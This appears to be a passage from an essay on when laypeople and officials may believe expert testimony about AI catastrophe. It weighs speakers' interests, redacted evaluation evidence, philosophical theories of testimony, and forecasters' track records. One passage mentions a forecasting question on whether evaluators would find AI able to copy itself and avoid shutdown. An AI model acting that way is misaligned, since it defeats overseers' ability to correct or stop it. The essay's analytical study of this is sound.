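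Novelty is another possible defeater. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on this scale, so a default of trusting what we are told about familiar subjects may not cover warnings of one. But novelty is no evidence that the warnings are false, and it counts equally against trusting someone who says that AI will turn out like earlier technologies.

### Interests on every side

The reader might also suspect that the speakers have something to gain. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses leaders of technology companies of promoting a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. On this view, a warning also advertises the product, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. Reassurance can be profitable too. Anthropic has filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to offer its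 shares to the public, and it would presumably like investors to think its models are safe.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an argument about Anthropic's motives. Nathan Calvin, a critic, listed the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of safety measures that he said had cost the company a great deal, including strict safeguards against biological weapons. He added that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. He is right, so a possible motive is weak evidence by itself.

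People outside the companies have interests as well, so a reader who disqualified every speaker with an interest would have hardly anyone left to listen to. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. MIRI publishes a copy of *The Problem* on a website where it also asks for donations. Kapoor and colleagues set out their more measured outlook in an article announcing that they have founded a research organisation based on that outlook.

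A more useful question is how likely each speaker was to say what he did if it were false. Suppose a company would call its models low-risk with 95 per cent probability if they were and 80 per cent if they were not. Its statement should raise a reader's confidence that they are low-risk from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. Suppose an employee would resign and accuse the company of recklessness with 10 per cent probability if it were reckless and 2 per cent if it were not. His resignation and accusation should raise her confidence that it is reckless from 50 to 83 per cent. These invented figures illustrate why a statement against the speaker's interests can deserve more attention than one that serves them.

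The cost mainly shows that the employee is sincere. He may still be mistaken, and he may have joined a safety team because he already feared AI. So when safety researchers agree that AI is dangerous, it may be partly because people who already thought so chose the job, as with the audience at Harvard.

### An official with time to check

Suppose a government official has six months to find out how serious the risk is. She can question people who have tested the systems, as a US Senate subcommittee did in September 2026. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that policymakers need factual information about what evaluators have observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The official can compare his account with the records of an incident, ask the company concerned for its version, and have other specialists look for mistakes. She can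 also examine the arguments for conditional claims and find out what the speakers stand to gain.

She can't check a probability of extinction in the same way. Cotra observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. When a model does well on tests of alignment, it is hard to tell whether its training merely taught it to pass them. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with the company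 that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Unless the official can see the evidence Anthropic removed, she has to take the evaluators' word for what it showed.

The official also has to notice what a survey measured. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security from the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level of risk they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each respondent set that level individually. One person's limit might have been 0.1 per cent and another's 20 per cent, so she can't turn the result into a probability of catastrophe.

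Suppose she nevertheless finds that the researchers who warn of extinction understand the systems well, give reasons that survive criticism, and did not all get their opinions from the same source. The table shows whether each hearer may believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

| View | Gardener | Newspaper reader | Official, after these findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume, read as a global reductionist | No; she has no record of such reports | No, for the same reason | Only as far as her own observations support it |
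| Reid and Burge | Yes, unless she ought to have doubts | Only if she can answer her doubts about the speakers | Yes |
| Fricker | No; she can't tell whether her friend is competent | Only with evidence that the speakers are competent | Yes |
| Lackey | Probably not | Perhaps, if the researchers' statements are in fact reliable | Yes, on the same condition |
| Freedman | No; too much is at stake for her | Only with strong evidence | Yes, if the evidence is strong enough |
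| Bräuer | Yes, while little depends on it | Yes in conversation, if her doubts are answered, but not when choosing a career | Yes, because she has evidence of special competence |

On nearly all these views, the gardener may believe that her friend is worried, and the newspaper reader may believe that qualified people think there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

### How far the views converge

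Judging from the last two columns, the dispute seems to matter less for people who know something about the subject.

1. Both reductionists and anti-reductionists say that a hearer with an undefeated defeater should not believe what she is told.
2. An informed hearer knows that experts disagree, that speakers have interests, and that nobody has observed an event like this.
3. These facts are defeaters for an AI catastrophe claim, and for a claim that there is no danger.
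4. She can overcome them only with evidence that particular speakers are sincere and competent.
5. So an anti-reductionist has to ask her for the same positive reasons as a reductionist.

Step 3 needs the qualification that disagreement counts strongly against confident claims in either direction but less strongly against a modest claim of serious risk. Step 4 is the weakest, because a hearer can sometimes remove a doubt without learning anything good about the speaker.

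Suppose the newspaper reader doubted Hubinger only because of the London survey's headline, and she then learns that the survey asked about people's greatest worry, not about probabilities. Her doubt was mistaken, so she drops it. An anti-reductionist would say she may believe him again, but Fricker would say she still knows nothing about whether he is good at estimating such risks. The two views therefore agree only when the hearer's doubts are well founded, as most informed hearers' doubts about AI claims probably are.

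Even then, the convergence doesn't include the strictest reading of Hume, which requires reasons independent of all testimony. Most of the official's evidence about the researchers comes from other people, including METR's evaluators, whom she has to trust about material she has not seen. Fricker and Burge can accept this, but if the strictest reading is right, almost nobody could be justified in believing that the risk is serious, or that it is not. That seems a better reason to reject the requirement than to stop listening to experts.

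Reductionists and anti-reductionists still disagree about where the burden lies when nobody has given any reasons, and so about whether the gardener may believe her friend. Neither position settles whether a company should have to prove its models are safe before releasing them. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a strict reductionist could demand such proof without believing a catastrophe is likely.

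The reductionist seems to have the better case about the gardener. An honest friend's word is good evidence about most things people discuss at lunch, but his honesty does little to show that he can judge the chance of human extinction. She can treat what he said as a reason to find out more without yet believing it, and she could begin by asking him where he heard it.

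## What the speakers' track records can show

The newspaper reader and the official both need evidence that particular speakers are competent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge for herself. He thinks he can answer this without deciding whether hearers have a presumptive right to believe what they are told. Even if a hearer may believe each expert by default, she can't believe both once they contradict each other, so she has to find out more about them.

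### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests that the novice could look at

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- whether further experts agree with one of them
- what other experts think of their ability, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He suspects that track records may be the most useful evidence, but it is unclear how a layperson who can't answer questions in the experts' field could tell whether their earlier answers were right.

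Goldman replies that a novice who can't assess a statement now may be able to check it easily later. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she knows something they don't. Some questions also have too many possible answers for guesswork to succeed, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

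Goldman admits that novices often can't find out an expert's record, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can settle disputes by assessing the experts. But many people have published forecasts about AI, and some can now be checked as easily as the prediction of an eclipse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people whose forecasts over periods of up to about two years had been unusually accurate. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people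 changed their minds, although the institute paid them for being persuasive.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results in AI and the probability each group had given to each result.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their eventual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
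| Their eventual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their eventual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' figure scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Both groups expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, did worse.

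For each row, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a ratio between two and four in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent. They are not, because rapid improvement in language models would raise all the scores together, so the true ratio is probably closer to that of a single row.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which turned out to be correct for AI.

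### People who expect rapid progress

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on another survey, in which, at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

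| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
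| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The record is good on what AI could do and mixed on its effects. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80 per cent of the ranges would have contained it. The share was 87 per cent for RE-Bench but only 58 per cent for revenue, so many respondents were overconfident about revenue.

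Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the technical questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A hearer therefore can't use this survey to decide which group to trust about the 2030s.

The institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best system at the time managed an hour and a half. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Within three weeks of the survey's launch, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

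### Scenarios and their graders

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kill everyone. Early in 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule.

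The overall figure depends heavily on how they calculated it. They averaged over categories because seven of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. If they had counted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. On the length of coding tasks, progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace shown in their published graph, but that graph contained an error. Measured against the model they had meant to use, progress ran at 104 per cent of the predicted pace. The grade is also somewhat out of date. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders noted that company revenue was ahead of the scenario and that valuations, which had been well behind, were about on trend.

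Professional forecasters at FutureSearch examined the scenario before publication and concluded that superhuman programming would take longer than its authors thought. During 2025 the authors moved towards this view, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back. On 10 November the AI Futures Project (2026) published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". So FutureSearch's caution looked right for about a year, but we don't yet know whether its forecast was right.

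Several outsiders have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three major predictions on track, one wrong and four undecided. It judged the clearest miss to be his claim that freely available models would fall far behind. In *How did Leo do?*, the clearest miss was revenue, which he had expected to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the best figure so far was $60 billion. Readers would therefore get a different idea of where his judgment fails depending on which review they read.

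### Individual speakers

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the track record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. A couple of years later he thought his own small team could build an AI more capable than humans, probably by about 2010. He was also confident that advanced AI would emerge suddenly from one small project without much computing power. Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky less about AI risk.

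Yudkowsky objected to the use of views he had held at about 20 and later publicly abandoned. Other critics complained that Garfinkel had listed failures and left out successes, such as taking the danger seriously long before most researchers did. Both objections are reasonable and weaken Garfinkel's list as evidence, but it still carries some weight. The nanotechnology forecast is particularly relevant because it is one of the few forecasts of human extinction old enough to have failed.

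In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Hinton then said he had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about that, but he had told people to act on the forecast, and anyone who did would have made a shortage of doctors worse.

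People who doubt that AI is dangerous, or that it will improve quickly, have made mistakes too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no system trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up on that benchmark, much sooner than Silver expected.

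Other doubts have proved correct. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, predicted in January 2025 that human-level general AI would not arrive that year, and it did not.

### How much a good record proves

Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely sets of answers, 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine and one has all ten. So the probability of getting at least eight right is 56 / 1,024, or 5.5 per cent. Luck could still explain such a record, because many people make forecasts about AI. Among 20 coin-flippers, the probability that at least one gets eight or more right is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68 per cent.

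Suppose that two of the 20 are skilled and have an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right. On average, 1.4 skilled people and 1.0 coin-flippers will score at least eight, so someone with such a record is only slightly more likely than not to be skilled. More questions would make it much easier to tell skill from luck, but few people have made even ten clear forecasts about AI.

This calculation assumes that the questions are as hard to predict as a coin toss. Anyone who had said each January that human-level AI would not arrive that year would have a perfect record so far, and would keep it until the year it arrived. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, so the rule was usually right, but it would not have predicted the Olympiad medal.

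The reverse problem affects the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions. The report has graded 69 of them, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. How good a hit rate of 48 per cent is depends on how likely most people thought the predictions were, which a reader can't judge without probabilities or a rival set of forecasts.

Vague wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong. One could defend LeCun by saying that a chatbot can answer the question about the table without having learned anything about tables. Even careful forecasters run into this problem. Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she had decided the prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the matter more ambiguous.

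The institute's panel had a similar problem. One question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) complains that even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI. The answers are also predictions of what other people will say, but the institute's report presented them as probabilities of the scenarios. The institute reworded the report after critics pointed this out.

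A speaker's admirers repeat his successes and his opponents repeat his failures, so what a newspaper reader has heard about him is a poor sample of his predictions. People who know how something turned out also tend to think it was more predictable than it was. To avoid both problems, a forecaster has to write down every forecast in advance, with a date and a probability. Cotra did this for 2025 and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue (Planned Obsolescence). She still came third out of the 421 people in the survey.

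### From capabilities to extinction

Nearly all these records concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. The hearer wants to know about extinction, and nobody can have a record of predicting that correctly, because nobody would be left to check.

Survival is weak evidence against a moderate warning. Suppose one expert gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 per cent, and a hearer trusts them equally. The first expert then gives survival a probability of 90 per cent, and the second gives it 99.9 per cent. If the decade passes safely, the ratio of these probabilities favours the second expert by only 1.11 to 1, so the hearer should be 53 per cent confident that the second was right. If both experts repeated their estimates every decade, she would need almost three centuries of survival to become 95 per cent confident.

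Bolder warnings are easier to test. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years unless governments act, and three years pass with neither extinction nor government action, the same hearer's confidence in the relaxed expert should rise from 50 to 77 per cent. Forecasts like Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology can therefore damage a forecaster's record, even though no forecast of extinction can improve it.

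There is a reasonable case that accuracy about the near future should make us trust someone at least a little more about extinction. She may base both sorts of forecast on the same view of AI. If she thinks that larger models will keep gaining abilities, and that sufficiently able systems will be hard to control, then rapid progress supports the first of these claims. It also counts against anyone who was confident of safety because they expected progress to be slow. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent if progress is rapid and 0.1 per cent if it is slow, and thinks rapid progress only 10 per cent likely. Her overall estimate is 0.19 per cent. If she comes to think rapid progress 60 per cent likely, it should rise to 0.64 per cent.

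Good calibration might also carry over to subjects where a forecaster gets no feedback. Someone whose 80 per cent forecasts come true about 80 per cent of the time has learned how much to trust her own judgment, and this may make her more careful on those subjects.

The sceptic's new estimate is still far below 10 per cent, however, because she and the worried expert disagree mostly about what very capable systems would do, and a record of predicting test scores is weak evidence about that. Hinton made his error about radiologists at a similar step, when he moved from what AI could do to what would happen as a result. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement over what a given result on AI's research abilities would imply for society. If experts agree about a measurement but disagree about its consequences, the one who predicted the measurement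 has no special claim to be right about the consequences.

Lack of feedback is another reason for doubt. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters in this field learn slowly whether they were accurate, and that short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Without feedback, estimates can become very unstable. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in terms of odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller for people used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

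The tournament gives the most direct evidence so far, and it is discouraging for anyone who hoped to learn whom to trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that those most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That could explain overconfidence in sceptics as well as pessimists.

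A null result from 38 questions, many of them about climate or weapons, does not show that accuracy about AI is irrelevant. The institute has said it will compare what its most accurate AI forecasters believe on other topics (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*), and more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. But there may be little to find, because people who disagree about extinction often expect the same things to happen in the near future.

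The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would bring their views together. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one worried participant and one sceptic by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

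Both groups already thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be and how soon. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

### Other ways to check

If track records can't settle the matter, the hearer has to rely on Goldman's other kinds of evidence and on the sort of explanation for a speaker's accuracy that Fricker ranks above the record.

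A novice could start with the experts' arguments. She often can't tell whether their premises are true, but Goldman thinks she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This would be some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a skilled debater can give the same impression without knowing more. In the institute's study, each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well but hardly changed its mind. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics relied more on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A hearer could ask which way of reasoning has produced better forecasts about other new technologies, but she would then be relying on track records again.

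Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to be wary of a company that assesses its own product. Knowing about interests is less useful when everyone has some interest in the answer, as seems to be the case with AI.

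Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all repeat one source, and Goldman adds that occasional dissent doesn't prove independence. If one expert adopts another's opinions 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they are true, his agreement adds no evidence. In the tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Some of the experts' agreement may come from that movement.

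A hearer can also ask what would change a speaker's mind. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and names an event she thinks 20 per cent likely. If it happens, her estimate will rise to about 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to about 0.4 per cent. Saying this in advance gives other people something to check, even though they can't check the claim about extinction itself. It also makes it much harder for her to explain away the evidence later.

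People can abuse this by naming events they know will never happen, or by finding a reason to ignore the events afterwards. So a novice has reason to ask whether a speaker has ever changed his mind in public, and why. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the study. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. A novice can check whether that happened, and can ask those three whether they would raise their estimates again if the attention faded.
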